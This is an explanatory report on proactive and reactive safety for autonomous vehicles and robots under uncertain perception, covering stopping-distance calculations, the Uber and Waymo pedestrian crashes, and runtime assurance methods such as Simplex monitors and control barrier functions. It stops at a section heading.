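# Proactive and Reactive Safety for Autonomous Systems When Perception Is Uncertain

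## What are proactive and reactive safety, and how does perception go wrong?

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves through them without a person at the controls, such as a driverless car, a drone, a warehouse robot or an aircraft flying itself. Its software has only sensor data, not the exact positions of everything nearby, so keeping the system safe takes more than mechanics. Perceptual uncertainty is the possible difference between the real surroundings and how the sensors and perception software represent them.

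Reactive safety covers measures that take effect after the system has observed or reliably inferred a hazard or a fault, such as emergency braking for a pedestrian in the road. Proactive safety covers measures that keep a safe response available before the system knows whether a hazard exists, such as slowing down beside a parked van that might hide a child. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of how self-driving vehicles plan for events that may or may not happen.

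### From sensor to brake

A car is travelling at 40 mph towards a pedestrian who has just stepped off the kerb. Its cameras record light, its lidar times reflected laser pulses and its radar times radio echoes. In the standard architecture, as described in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026), perception software reduces these measurements to a state estimate, a map of the immediate surroundings, and a list of moving objects with their positions and velocities. The state estimate gives the best available values for the car's own position, heading and speed. A global planner supplies the route. A local planner turns the next stretch of the route into a motion the car can physically carry out, and a controller converts that motion into steering, throttle and brake commands. Some systems add a final safety filter, which changes any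 command that would break a safety condition, but as little as possible.

The system loses much of its accuracy at the perception step, and later steps have little chance of recovering it. The planner uses the list of detected objects rather than the pixels, so it doesn't account for a pedestrian who is missing from the list. A safety filter that uses the same list also misses that pedestrian.

Delay builds up at every stage from sensor input to actuator output, and the total is called *end-to-end latency*. *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025) includes both computing and moving data between programs in this total. He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, timed a full-size vehicle running the open-source driving software Autoware and found a mean delay of 522 milliseconds between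 perception and decision. Passing messages between programs took 369 of those milliseconds, so over two thirds of the delay was unrelated to how hard the scene was to interpret. At 40 mph, a car travels more than nine metres in 522 milliseconds, before the brakes begin to act. Replacing the message system with shared memory cut the mean to 290 milliseconds. These figures come from one vehicle, and commercial fleets may well do better.

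Driving software tolerates some delay, but beyond a certain point its performance drops sharply. *SWIFT* (2026), which presents a driving system that separates quick control decisions from slower scene analysis, reports a simulator test with artificial delays. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, the system had a driving score of 75.6 out of 100 and succeeded on 52 per cent of routes. The score fell to 50.2 at 500 milliseconds and 11.3 at one second, when the system succeeded on fewer than 1 per cent of routes. The test probably overstates the effect of delay alone, because the planner also made decisions less often as the delay grew, down to one per second when the delay was one second.

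### Seven ways to be wrong

*Measurement noise* is scatter around the correct value. A laser scanner might put a parked car at 29.97 metres on one pulse and 30.02 on the next. Calibration drift can look like noise at first, but averaging repeated measurements does not remove it. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which corrupts perception output in simulation, attributes this drift to temperature changes and mechanical shock. The smallest camera rotation it tests is five degrees, which shifts an object 40 metres away sideways by about 3.5 metres, roughly the width of a lane.

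A *missed object* is on the road but not on the list. In recorded driving data, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, found a real car in the vehicle's own lane for which the detector had no matching object for about 16 seconds. A *false detection* is an entry on the list that matches no real object. In one case they found, a tracking program followed a phantom some 20 to 25 metres ahead for 19 seconds. They calculated that braking for the phantom would have reduced the vehicle's speed by a cumulative 26 km/h, while the missed car would have required braking of at most 2.4 m/s², much gentler than an emergency stop.

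Most errors in their two datasets would have demanded even less, and between 65 and 93 per cent fell below their thresholds for a critical error. No vehicle was responding to the errors, so these figures are shares of errors, not crash rates. How long an error lasts matters a good deal. In a worked case in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), missing a stopped car in a single camera frame would have done no harm. After nine consecutive misses, the tracker, which carries objects over from one frame to the next, drops the car, and five more misses lead to a crash.

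*Wrong classification* means that the system detects an object but gives it the wrong label. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and labelled her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Driving software usually relies on an object's label to predict where it will go, and the Uber software never predicted her path correctly.

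*Delay* makes the list out of date, and some of it is deliberate. Uber's engineers had built in a feature called action suppression, which held back planned braking for one second so that the car would not brake violently for false alarms, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. In Tempe, the same delay applied when a real person was in front of the car.

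An *occlusion* is an area that the sensors cannot see because something blocks the view. According to a notice from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, a Waymo robotaxi in Santa Monica struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact (quoted in Education Week, 2026). If the company's account is right, no sensor malfunctioned, but the SUV hid the child from the sensors until very late.

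*Out-of-distribution input* is sensor data unlike the data the perception software was trained on. Freeway roadworks are a plausible example. *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (ABC7, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 after some had driven into closed zones in San Francisco and Phoenix. The software reportedly could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that by the end of November the company had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over closed freeway lanes and failures to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo's training data is not public, so classing the roadworks as out-of-distribution input is an inference.

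A safety guarantee depends on whether errors have known bounds. Engineers can measure a sensor's noise, or the slowest response of a computer, and add a margin of that size. For an occluded area, the system can work out which region it cannot see, and an assumed top speed limits how fast anything can come out of it. A missed pedestrian has no comparable bound, because the system's list of objects contains no position for her from which to measure an error.

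Fraunhofer's *Uncertainty in autonomous systems, part 1* classifies much the same uncertainties by degree. Statistical uncertainty can be described with probabilities, scenario uncertainty can be described only with a list of possible outcomes, and the highest degree is ignorance that nobody is aware of. Formal safety proofs mostly cover the lower end of this scale. According to Zheng and colleagues, they typically assume bounded estimation errors, and strict guarantees tend to fail with out-of-distribution input because nobody can determine the size of the mismatch in advance.

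### Is the question still open?

Zheng and colleagues classify safety methods by whether the safety-relevant fact is already resolved when the system acts. In their highway example, a car in the next lane may cut in. A reactive planner follows its normal plan until the system has observed or reliably inferred the cut-in, then applies a prepared response, which in their example is a conservative stop. A proactive planner computes an initial stretch of driving that suits both possibilities and a separate continuation for each. It commits to one continuation only once the system can distinguish the two possibilities.

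While the other driver remains uncommitted, they may or may not cut in, so the case calls for proactive reasoning whatever the estimated probability. In practice, somebody has to choose a threshold above which the software treats the cut-in as a fact, and the paper gives 0.95 as an illustration. Planning ahead does not by itself make a method proactive. If a crossing is certain to stay clear for two seconds and then fill up, a planner that allows for the change is still reactive in the paper's sense, because it has only one possible future to consider.

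The word "reliably" is important because a confident but wrong detection still meets the condition for reactive treatment as far as the software can compute, and any guarantee built on that detection rests on the same mistake. Zheng and colleagues accept this and make reactive treatment conditional on the calibration and reliability of the inference behind it. They also exclude small sensor noise from the scheme. They define a contingency as a switch between distinct situations, such as a clear road and an occupied one, and noise as a continuous error within one situation.

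Their taxonomy combines this test with the source of the problem. Internal contingencies are faults in the vehicle, such as a failed sensor or a burst tyre, while external ones come from hidden areas, other drivers and unfamiliar scenes. In the literature they surveyed, most methods for internal faults are reactive. These faults tend to be abrupt and require the vehicle to stabilise or stop at once. Work on interaction with other drivers is increasingly proactive. These patterns describe published research and do not show which approach prevents more crashes. Some faults also develop gradually, as with calibration drift, and for a while it may be unclear whether a fault exists.

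Other authors use "proactive" more loosely. Wolf's *Ensuring Safe Autonomy* (2024) uses it for cautious behaviour that takes in the wider context. For example, a car keeps a safe distance from the one ahead, which swerves at the last moment around a broken-down truck. The gap was adequate behind a moving car but is too short for a stationary obstacle. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies the word to agents that maintain themselves before anything forces them to. The word can also describe checks made at design time. Below, "proactive safety" means acting during operation while the relevant fact is unresolved. This report refers to cautious behaviour and design-time checks by those names.

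### Safe now and safe for good

Whether a safe response is still available depends on approach speed as well as distance to the hazard. Derajić gives the example of a robot moving in a straight line towards a wall. Each state of the robot is a point on a graph, with distance from the wall on the horizontal axis and approach speed on the vertical axis. The *safe set* contains the states that violate no safety requirement at that moment, which here means every state in which the robot is not inside the wall.

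Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a curve marking the distance the robot needs to stop starts at the wall at zero speed and bends away from it as speed rises. On the side of the curve away from the wall, the robot can always stop in time. That region is a *control-invariant set*, a part of the safe set in which the system can remain indefinitely by choosing suitable actions. Between the curve and the wall, the robot has not yet collided but will crash whatever it does. Those states and the collision states form the *inevitable failure set*.

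A set S within the safe set is control-invariant if for every state x in S there is an allowed action u such that f(x, u) is also in S, where f gives the next state. Checking one step is enough because the next state is also in S, so the same condition applies there. Many sets can satisfy this condition, and the largest is the region beyond the braking curve.

Authors use different names for these sets. Derajić and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) use "safe set" only for the control-invariant kind and "constraint set" for states that are merely acceptable now. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) calls the inevitable failure set a "backward reachable tube".

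Perception problems can affect safety in two ways. An error in the state estimate puts the robot at the wrong point on the graph, possibly on the wrong side of the curve. An occlusion moves the boundaries. Zheng and colleagues model a blocked view as a smaller safe set with unchanged vehicle dynamics, since the car must allow for someone who may be in the hidden area. When the view becomes blocked, a state that was certified safe a moment earlier can fall outside the certified region before the car has moved.

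### Late action, early computation

A safety filter acts reactively, changing commands only when the state nears the edge of a control-invariant set, but engineers must find that edge first. One established method, described in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), starts from the states that violate the constraints and works backward through the system's dynamics to find the states from which violation is unavoidable. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) sets up the calculation as a game in which the controller makes its best move and a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, makes the worst one. The computation grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state, so engineers usually do it in advance.

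Zheng and colleagues call this preparation "itself a look-ahead/proactive computation", using "proactive" in its design-time sense. Proactive planners also borrow from reactive safety. They look only a limited time ahead, so a plan that is safe for those few seconds may end in a state from which the system can no longer stay safe. Zheng and colleagues therefore require every continuation of the plan to end inside a control-invariant set, where a reactive filter can take over.

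Even with a perfect set computed in advance, a reactive filter does not respond until the relevant fact is established, so it cannot prevent failure if detection comes only after the vehicle has entered the inevitable failure set.

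## Why can reacting to a detected hazard come too late?

A driver who rounds a blind bend and finds a fallen tree across the road may brake perfectly and still hit it. Any mistake came earlier, in the speed at which the car entered the bend. The argument for acting early applies the same reasoning to autonomous systems. It has five premises:

1. Detection takes time. Some interval always passes between the moment a hazard comes into view and the moment the brakes begin to act.
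2. Braking takes distance, and the distance grows with the square of the speed.
3. At any given speed, there is therefore a distance within which a vehicle cannot avoid an obstacle in its path, whatever it does. A vehicle that close is in the inevitable failure set.
4. Some hazards first become detectable within that distance.
5. A purely reactive system does nothing about a hazard until it has detected it.

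A purely reactive system therefore cannot avoid a hazard that appears so close. To avoid it, the vehicle must already be moving more slowly, or be further away, when the hazard appears.

If hazards can appear too close for a car to react in time, early action is the only way to avoid some collisions, though whether a car should slow down beside every parked van is a separate question. Nobody seriously disputes the physics, but people disagree about how often hazards appear that close and about drawbacks that the argument leaves out.

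People, like machines, take time to detect a hazard. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) presents a computer model of a driver whose delay has several causes. The simulated driver has to infer another vehicle's speed from how quickly its image grows, and does not notice growth below a certain rate. Evidence that the current plan is failing then has to build up to a threshold before the driver makes a new one, and moving a foot between the pedals takes another 0.2 seconds. The researchers, from Delft University of Technology and the robotaxi company Waymo, tuned the model by hand on conflicts with a car braking ahead and with an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane. They then tested it, with the same settings, on conflicts with a car failing to give way at a junction. They report that the model closely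 matched the timing and type of evasive action that human drivers took.

### How fast is slow enough?

Suppose a vehicle travelling at speed v can see a distance d along its path, and something stationary comes into view at the far end. For a time t, which covers detection, computing and the lag in the brakes, the vehicle carries on at the same speed and covers a distance vt. It then brakes with a constant deceleration a, which takes a further v²/(2a). It stops just in time if

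vt + v²/(2a) = d.

Multiplying by 2a and rearranging gives v² + 2atv − 2ad = 0. This quadratic equation has one positive solution, which is the highest speed that still allows a stop:

v = a(√(t² + 2d/a) − t).

Suppose a vehicle can see 10 metres ahead, starts braking after a delay of 0.5 seconds and decelerates at 6 m/s², which is firm braking on a dry road. The highest speed from which it can stop within the visible distance is 6 × (√(0.5² + 2 × 10/6) − 0.5) = 8.4 metres per second, or about 30 km/h. If a parked van cuts the view to 8 metres, that speed falls to 7.2 metres per second, or about 26 km/h.

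| Visible distance | Highest speed with a 0.5 s delay | Highest speed with no delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 19 km/h | 28 km/h |
| 8 m | 26 km/h | 35 km/h |
| 10 m | 30 km/h | 39 km/h |
| 20 m | 46 km/h | 56 km/h |
| 40 m | 69 km/h | 79 km/h |

Losing two metres of view lowers the permissible speed by only 4 km/h, but a car that ignores the loss and keeps to 30 km/h with 8 metres of view will hit the obstacle at about 18 km/h. Each metre of braking takes the same amount off the *square* of the speed, so the last metres reduce the speed most. Braking at 6 m/s², the car would need the two lost metres to slow from 18 km/h to a standstill.

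Faster computing helps only up to a point. With 10 metres of view, the new message system in the Autoware vehicle described earlier would raise the permissible speed by about 4 km/h. Even with no delay at all, the vehicle could not exceed 39 km/h, because it would need the full 10 metres to brake. The limit also depends on grip. If a wet road halves the deceleration to 3 m/s², the permissible speed with 10 metres of view and a half-second delay falls from 30 to 23 km/h.

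A person can also reduce the delay before knowing whether there is a hazard, without yet slowing down. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a driver who prepares to brake when approaching a crosswalk with a blocked view. If the driver's foot is already over the brake, and this saves the 0.2 seconds in the Delft and Waymo model, the limit for 10 metres rises by more than 3 km/h.

In the formula, d is the distance between the vehicle and the hazard when the system detects it, which may be well after a person could have seen it. A hazard moving towards the vehicle uses up some of that distance, so two cars meeting on a single-track road each need to be able to stop in about half the distance visible ahead.

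The formula also leaves out steering. In the simulations by Schumann and colleagues, the driver sometimes avoided a braking car ahead by swerving without braking. A vehicle moving too fast to stop in time is therefore not always in the inevitable failure set, because it may have room to steer around the obstacle. A narrow street with stopped cars on one side often doesn't have that room.

### Santa Monica, 23 January 2026

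The Waymo collision in Santa Monica, mentioned earlier as a case of occlusion, involved speeds close to those in the 8-metre example. The fullest public account is the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which draws on video from a school surveillance camera and from the car.

Shortly before 8.30 on a Friday morning, a driverless Waymo Jaguar dropped off a passenger on Pearl Street, at the stop sign in front of an elementary school. Now empty, it turned left into 24th Street and headed north. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for the junction the Waymo had just left. A 9-year-old girl got out of the right rear door of the fifth vehicle, went towards its front and crossed quickly through the gap between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Suburban stood between the approaching Waymo and the gap.

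The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but still struck the girl near its front-right headlight. She had come from the car's left, so she was almost past it when it hit her. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries that did not require an ambulance. A Waymo remote assistance worker in Michigan called 911.

The crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, only about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of an adjacent 15 mph zone. The preliminary report does not record the car exceeding either limit. A car can go from 15 to 17 mph in eight metres by accelerating at less than 1 m/s², which a passenger would hardly notice.

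NHTSA's earlier notice opening its investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), describes the SUV as double-parked, not queued at a stop sign. Either way, it was drop-off time at a school, when a child may get out of any stopped car. The notice also mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Police said the girl crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school*.

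Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the impact speed at under 6 mph. The NTSB's preliminary report confirms the 17 mph approach speed but gives no impact speed. If both figures are right, braking reduced the square of the car's speed by about 17² − 6² = 253. The same braking, begun at the same point, would have stopped a car travelling at √253, or about 16 mph, which is only 1 mph slower than the actual approach.

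This is an illustration, not a reconstruction of the crash. It assumes constant deceleration, treats rounded speeds as exact, and leaves out the girl's movement, although a slower car would have reached her later, when she might already have been clear of it. Under these assumptions, at an approach speed of 15 mph, the limit that applied 12 metres earlier, the car would have stopped with about a tenth of its braking distance to spare. At 25 mph, the limit where the crash happened, it would have hit her at about 19 mph.

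The comparison with 25 mph favours Waymo. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco similarly said in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit in school zones, unlike many human drivers, and that a faster car would have done far more harm. The Jaguar was travelling 8 mph below the limit, perhaps as a precaution or perhaps because it was still accelerating after the turn.

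### Compared with which driver?

In the same statement, Waymo said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The company said the difference between that speed and its car's demonstrated the system's "material safety benefit".

If the human driver and the autonomous car brake equally hard, at 6 to 8 m/s², the human needs to start braking only a quarter to a third of a second later to hit the child at 14 mph instead of 6. A computer could quite plausibly react that much faster than a person.

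The comparison is limited, though, because its model, NIEON (a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict), covers only how soon a person might respond to a threat. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the comparison begins too late. He points out that the model does not consider whether the car should have been more cautious before the child became visible. In his view, it is normal for a child to step out from between stopped vehicles outside a school at dropoff time.

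The speed formula supports him on this point. With a delay of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², a car that slows from 17 mph to 6 mph at impact had about 8 metres of warning. A human driver with the same 8 metres and an extra third of a second of delay can still stop from about 13 mph. On these assumptions, approaching 4 mph slower fully makes up for the human's slower reflexes. Koopman drew a similar comparison in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), saying that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

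His criticism rests partly on guesswork. He wrote without seeing the video, and he acknowledges that nobody outside the company knew whether the car had already adapted to its surroundings. He contrasts a careful driver with a robot that drives obliviously at the posted limit, but this car was going 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, including what the child was doing before she emerged.

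Besides slowing down, a vehicle can move over or take a different route as a precaution. Six days before the Santa Monica crash, a Zoox robotaxi hit the opening door of a parked car. Zoox called the contact unavoidable, but Koopman replies that a careful driver who had just watched someone park might have slowed down or moved over within the lane. For Santa Monica, he also suggests a different route. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that school districts in Austin and Atlanta had already asked Waymo not to offer rides during school pick-up and drop-off hours, although their complaint was about cars passing stopped school buses.

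In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a broader model called ReD, short for Reference Driver, based on the work with Delft. The company says ReD can represent how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids conflicts altogether, while many older models cover only last-second manoeuvres. The published research gives this some support, since one of the simulated driver's goals in Schumann and colleagues' model is to keep a safety margin large enough to avoid situations in which a collision may become unavoidable. But all three of their test scenarios involve another vehicle, and none includes a pedestrian. The 14 mph figure came from the older model, according to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026). A more useful comparison would start the simulated driver at the stop sign on Pearl Street and record its speed when the girl appears.

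Federal investigators are also looking at what happened before she came into view. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of an estimated 3,067 vehicles to find out whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The agency also planned to examine how the system is meant to behave around schools, whether it keeps to posted speed limits there, and what it does after an impact. In later questions, which Waymo reproduced in its reply, NHTSA asked how the company maps school zones and determines their speed limits, how its cars recognise children and groups of children, and how often each car had driven through a school zone. It also requested video of the 30 seconds before contact, a much longer period than the second or two in which reflexes could matter.

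The NTSB is separately investigating the probable cause. It can recommend changes but, unlike NHTSA, cannot enforce them. As of early December 2026, neither agency appears to have announced a result, including any finding on whether 17 mph was too fast. The NTSB's preliminary report, released on 3 March, describes every aspect of the crash as still under investigation. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report from 9 November about a different inquiry, mentions NHTSA's Santa Monica investigation without giving an outcome.

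### When early action matters less

The argument is weak when hazards are visible from far away. In the Uber crash in Tempe, the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. A car at 45 mph travels about 113 metres in that time but needs only about 44 metres to stop, given the delay and braking assumed above. The system had enough time to react, but it misjudged where she was going and then held back its braking. Slowing down in advance would have made the crash less severe, but responding properly to what the sensors had already detected was the more direct remedy.

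Slowing down can also create hazards. A car that slows to 26 km/h on a fast road because a lorry might be hiding a pedestrian may be hit from behind. Some vehicles can't slow down much. A fixed-wing aircraft has to stay above its stall speed, so its pilot or autopilot prepares for trouble by maintaining altitude and a clear escape route. This has the same aim as slowing a car, but the formula for stopping within the visible distance doesn't apply.

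A harder problem is deciding which unseen hazards to allow for. Schumann and colleagues faced a similar problem with visible vehicles. If their simulated driver had given equal weight to every movement another car could physically make, it would have predicted that any car in the next lane would swerve across, and taken evasive action for no reason. They therefore had it assume that others follow the rules of the road until there is evidence to the contrary. People make much the same assumption when they drive, and traffic would barely move if they didn't.

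A planner that assumes road users follow traffic rules will not expect a child to cross between stopped cars, away from the crosswalk. When she is out of sight, there is no direct evidence to correct that assumption, so the planner has to judge from the surroundings whether to allow for a hidden child. Drivers have good reason to expect children in the road outside a school at half past eight, but on an empty industrial estate at midnight, the same expectation would mostly waste time. A planner that overestimates the risk will raise false alarms and drive too cautiously.

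Reacting late can still greatly reduce harm, even where acting earlier would have been better. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a car that brakes from 17 to 6 mph loses about 88 per cent of its energy before impact. The attentive human driver in Waymo's comparison would have hit the child at 14 mph, after losing only 32 per cent. Energy is a rough guide to injury, but lower impact energy tends to mean less severe injury, and the girl walked away. A fast reaction also doesn't depend on forecasting where a child might be hiding, so it still helps when the forecast is wrong.

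Hasty reactions carry risks too, particularly when they involve more than braking. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) describes a crash in which one of the company's human test drivers reacted quickly to avoid a collision he thought was coming, and so contributed to a different one that injured someone. Waymo's explanation was that people often have to make split-second decisions without enough context. A computer can decide faster, but if it has only just detected the hazard, it may not have much more context than the driver did.

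## How does runtime assurance override an untrusted controller?

Runtime assurance builds reactions that engineers have prepared and checked in advance into a vehicle's control system, so the vehicle depends less on good judgement in the last second. A trusted monitor watches an untrusted controller and can override it during operation. The untrusted controller may be a neural network, a conventional program too complicated to verify, or a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* points out that engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification after updating the untrusted controller, because the safety proof doesn't depend on how that controller works.

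Many designs follow the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using simplicity to control complexity* (2001). An untrusted controller does the normal driving. A fallback controller performs worse, but engineers have verified that it keeps the vehicle safe. The monitor checks the vehicle's state at regular intervals, and a switching rule determines which controller's commands reach the motors and brakes. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with a second set of controls, where the student may drive as long as the instructor can still step in. The hard part of designing the switching rule is letting the untrusted controller drive as much as possible while keeping the vehicle safe, since always using the fallback controller would be safe too.

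### One decision cycle

Suppose a warehouse robot is heading for a wall at 2 m/s. The untrusted controller can accelerate the robot at up to 1 m/s². The fallback controller brakes at 2 m/s² until the robot stops, then keeps it stopped. Every half second, the monitor reads the robot's position and speed, calculates where the untrusted controller could take it before the next check, and selects which controller to run until then.

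The monitor must switch to the fallback controller while the robot still has room to stop. A rule that switches only if the robot could hit the wall before the next check can switch too late. Suppose the wall is 1.2 metres away and the next check is in half a second. At full acceleration, the robot would cover 1.125 metres in that time, so the rule leaves the untrusted controller in charge. If the robot does accelerate fully, at the next check it is 7.5 centimetres from the wall, moving at 2.5 m/s, and needs 1.56 metres to stop. The monitor then switches, but the robot hits the wall even though the fallback controller brakes as hard as it can.

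Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) demonstrate the same flaw in an abstract three-state system in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*. They add that looking ahead by any fixed extra amount does not fix the flaw in general, because a system that can no longer avoid failure may take longer than that to fail.

A safe rule has to test whether the fallback controller would still succeed after one more cycle of the untrusted controller. If d is the distance to the wall, v the speed, Δ the length of a cycle, a the highest acceleration and b the braking deceleration, the untrusted controller may continue only if

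d ≥ vΔ + ½aΔ² + (v + aΔ)²/(2b).

The first two terms are the distance covered during the cycle, and the last is the stopping distance from the speed reached at the end of the cycle. For the robot, the total is 2.69 metres, although it could stop from its present speed in one metre. Most of the difference comes from checking so rarely. With ten checks a second, the required distance falls to 1.31 metres.

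Miller and colleagues state the condition for any system by defining a *recoverable set*. The set contains no unsafe states, and from any state in it, one step of the fallback controller keeps the system in the set. It is therefore a control-invariant set tied to the fallback controller. The untrusted controller may act only if its action would keep the system in the set.

Suppose the system is in the set now. If the untrusted controller acts, the next state is in the set because the monitor has checked it. If the fallback controller acts, the next state is in the set by definition. A system that starts in the set therefore never leaves it.

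On a real computer, the fallback controller may not run as soon as the monitor selects it. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a programming framework for robots with runtime assurance, therefore makes the monitor look two cycles ahead, so that the fallback controller runs at least once before the system can leave the set. For the warehouse robot, this raises the required distance to 4.75 metres with half-second cycles, or 1.63 metres with tenth-second cycles. The monitor also accounts for every command the untrusted controller could physically issue, so the proof doesn't depend on that controller's code.

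This caution rules out some harmless behaviour. In another example from Miller and colleagues, the monitor stops the untrusted controller from passing through a state from which the fallback controller would crash, even though the untrusted controller always returns safely by itself. To allow more use of the untrusted controller, they trained a switching policy by trial and error, with a penalty for unsafe states too large for any reward to offset. In simulations of cars and aircraft, the policy often increased use of the untrusted controller by more than 50 per cent compared with two look-ahead monitors, although one of those monitors allowed more use in two of the more complicated scenarios. The policy caused no safety violations in the comparison, but this is weaker evidence than a proof covering every state.

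### Handing control back

After the fallback controller has slowed the robot, the monitor needs a rule for when to return control. If it returns control as soon as the switching condition clears, the untrusted controller may accelerate straight back to the boundary. The fallback controller then brakes again, and the two can alternate several times a second. This rapid switching, called *chattering*, makes the motion jerky and adds handovers, each of which has to happen on time.

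Desai and colleagues return control to the untrusted controller only inside a smaller region, where no possible command could take the system out of the protected set within two cycles. They also require the fallback controller to eventually reach this region from anywhere in the protected set, since otherwise the robot could stay safe but never resume its task. Once the untrusted controller regains control, it keeps it for at least one full cycle. The two controllers could still alternate from one cycle to the next, so a wide gap between the switching and return thresholds helps prevent this.

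The battery monitor on their test drone has such a gap. It triggers a landing if two more cycles of the flying that uses the most power could leave too little charge to land. It returns control only when the battery is more than 85 per cent charged, which in practice means after recharging. With a controller that steers around obstacles, a gap this wide would leave the slower fallback controller in charge for much of the trip.

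### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A safety filter leaves the untrusted controller in charge and corrects only its unsafe commands. One common kind uses a *control barrier function*, B(x), which gives each state x a number. The number is positive inside the permitted region, zero at its edge and negative outside. If f(x, u) is the next state after command u, the filter requires

B(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − γ)B(x),

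where γ is a constant above 0 and no greater than 1. If B is not negative now, it can't be negative after the next step, so the system stays in the region. A small γ makes the system approach the edge gradually. Among the commands that meet the condition, the filter selects the one closest to the command the untrusted controller proposed, u_nom:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to B(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − γ)B(x).

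In a one-dimensional example, a robot must stay at least a metre from a wall and can change speed instantly. Its distance from the wall is x, so B(x) = x − 1. In a half-second step towards the wall at speed u, the distance falls to x − 0.5u. The condition becomes x − 0.5u − 1 ≥ (1 − γ)(x − 1), which simplifies to u ≤ 2γ(x − 1).

Suppose the untrusted controller keeps proposing 1.5 m/s and γ is 0.2. At 6 metres, the limit is 2 m/s, so the filter changes nothing. At 3 metres, the limit is 0.8 m/s, so the filter reduces the command to 0.8 m/s. The table compares the next steps with those for γ = 1, which lets the robot move right up to the edge.

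| Time | Distance, γ = 0.2 | Speed, γ = 0.2 | Distance, γ = 1 | Speed, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3.00 m | 0.80 m/s | 3.00 m | 1.50 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 2.60 m | 0.64 m/s | 2.25 m | 1.50 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 2.28 m | 0.51 m/s | 1.50 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 2.02 m | 0.41 m/s | 1.00 m | 0 m/s |

The warehouse robot can brake at only 2 m/s², so it needs 0.56 metres to stop from 1.5 m/s. With this barrier function and γ = 1, it could still be moving at that speed 1.5 metres from the wall, which is only half a metre from the limit. No commands it can carry out would then keep it out of the forbidden zone. A valid barrier function for this robot therefore has to include braking distance.

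According to Zheng and colleagues, valid barrier functions are hard to construct for complex driving, and an invalid one can leave the filter with no permissible command during an aggressive cut-in. One remedy is to build the safe region from a prepared backup manoeuvre. Under the method's assumptions, the filter then always has a permissible command, but the region may be smaller than necessary. Many designs use a filter for small corrections and switch to a fallback controller when the filter finds no solution.

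Barrier functions have also reached full-size aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes their use on the VISTA F-16, an American research jet.

### Finding the largest safe region

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* computes the largest control-invariant set by solving the game between controller and disturbance described earlier. It gives each state x a value V(x), the smallest safety margin the system will have from that state on if both sides play optimally. The set contains all states with V(x) ≥ 0. With no disturbances, the warehouse robot comes closest to the wall where it stops after full braking, so V = d − v²/(2b). At 3 metres from the wall and 2 m/s, V is 2 metres.

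Most systems have no such simple formula, so software has to calculate V at every point of a grid. With 100 grid values for each quantity, two quantities need 10,000 points and five need ten billion. Zheng and colleagues put the practical limit for exact computation at about five quantities, unless engineers can split the problem into smaller parts. A car's two position coordinates, heading and speed make four. Another car adds about four more, which brings the grid to ten million billion points. One of the simulated aircraft scenarios in Miller and colleagues has 21 quantities.

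Engineers therefore use simplified models or a barrier function, whose region always lies inside the largest set and may be smaller. Researchers have also trained neural networks to approximate V for larger systems, but Zheng and colleagues describe certifying them for safety-critical vehicles as an open problem.

### A drone with 34 crashes

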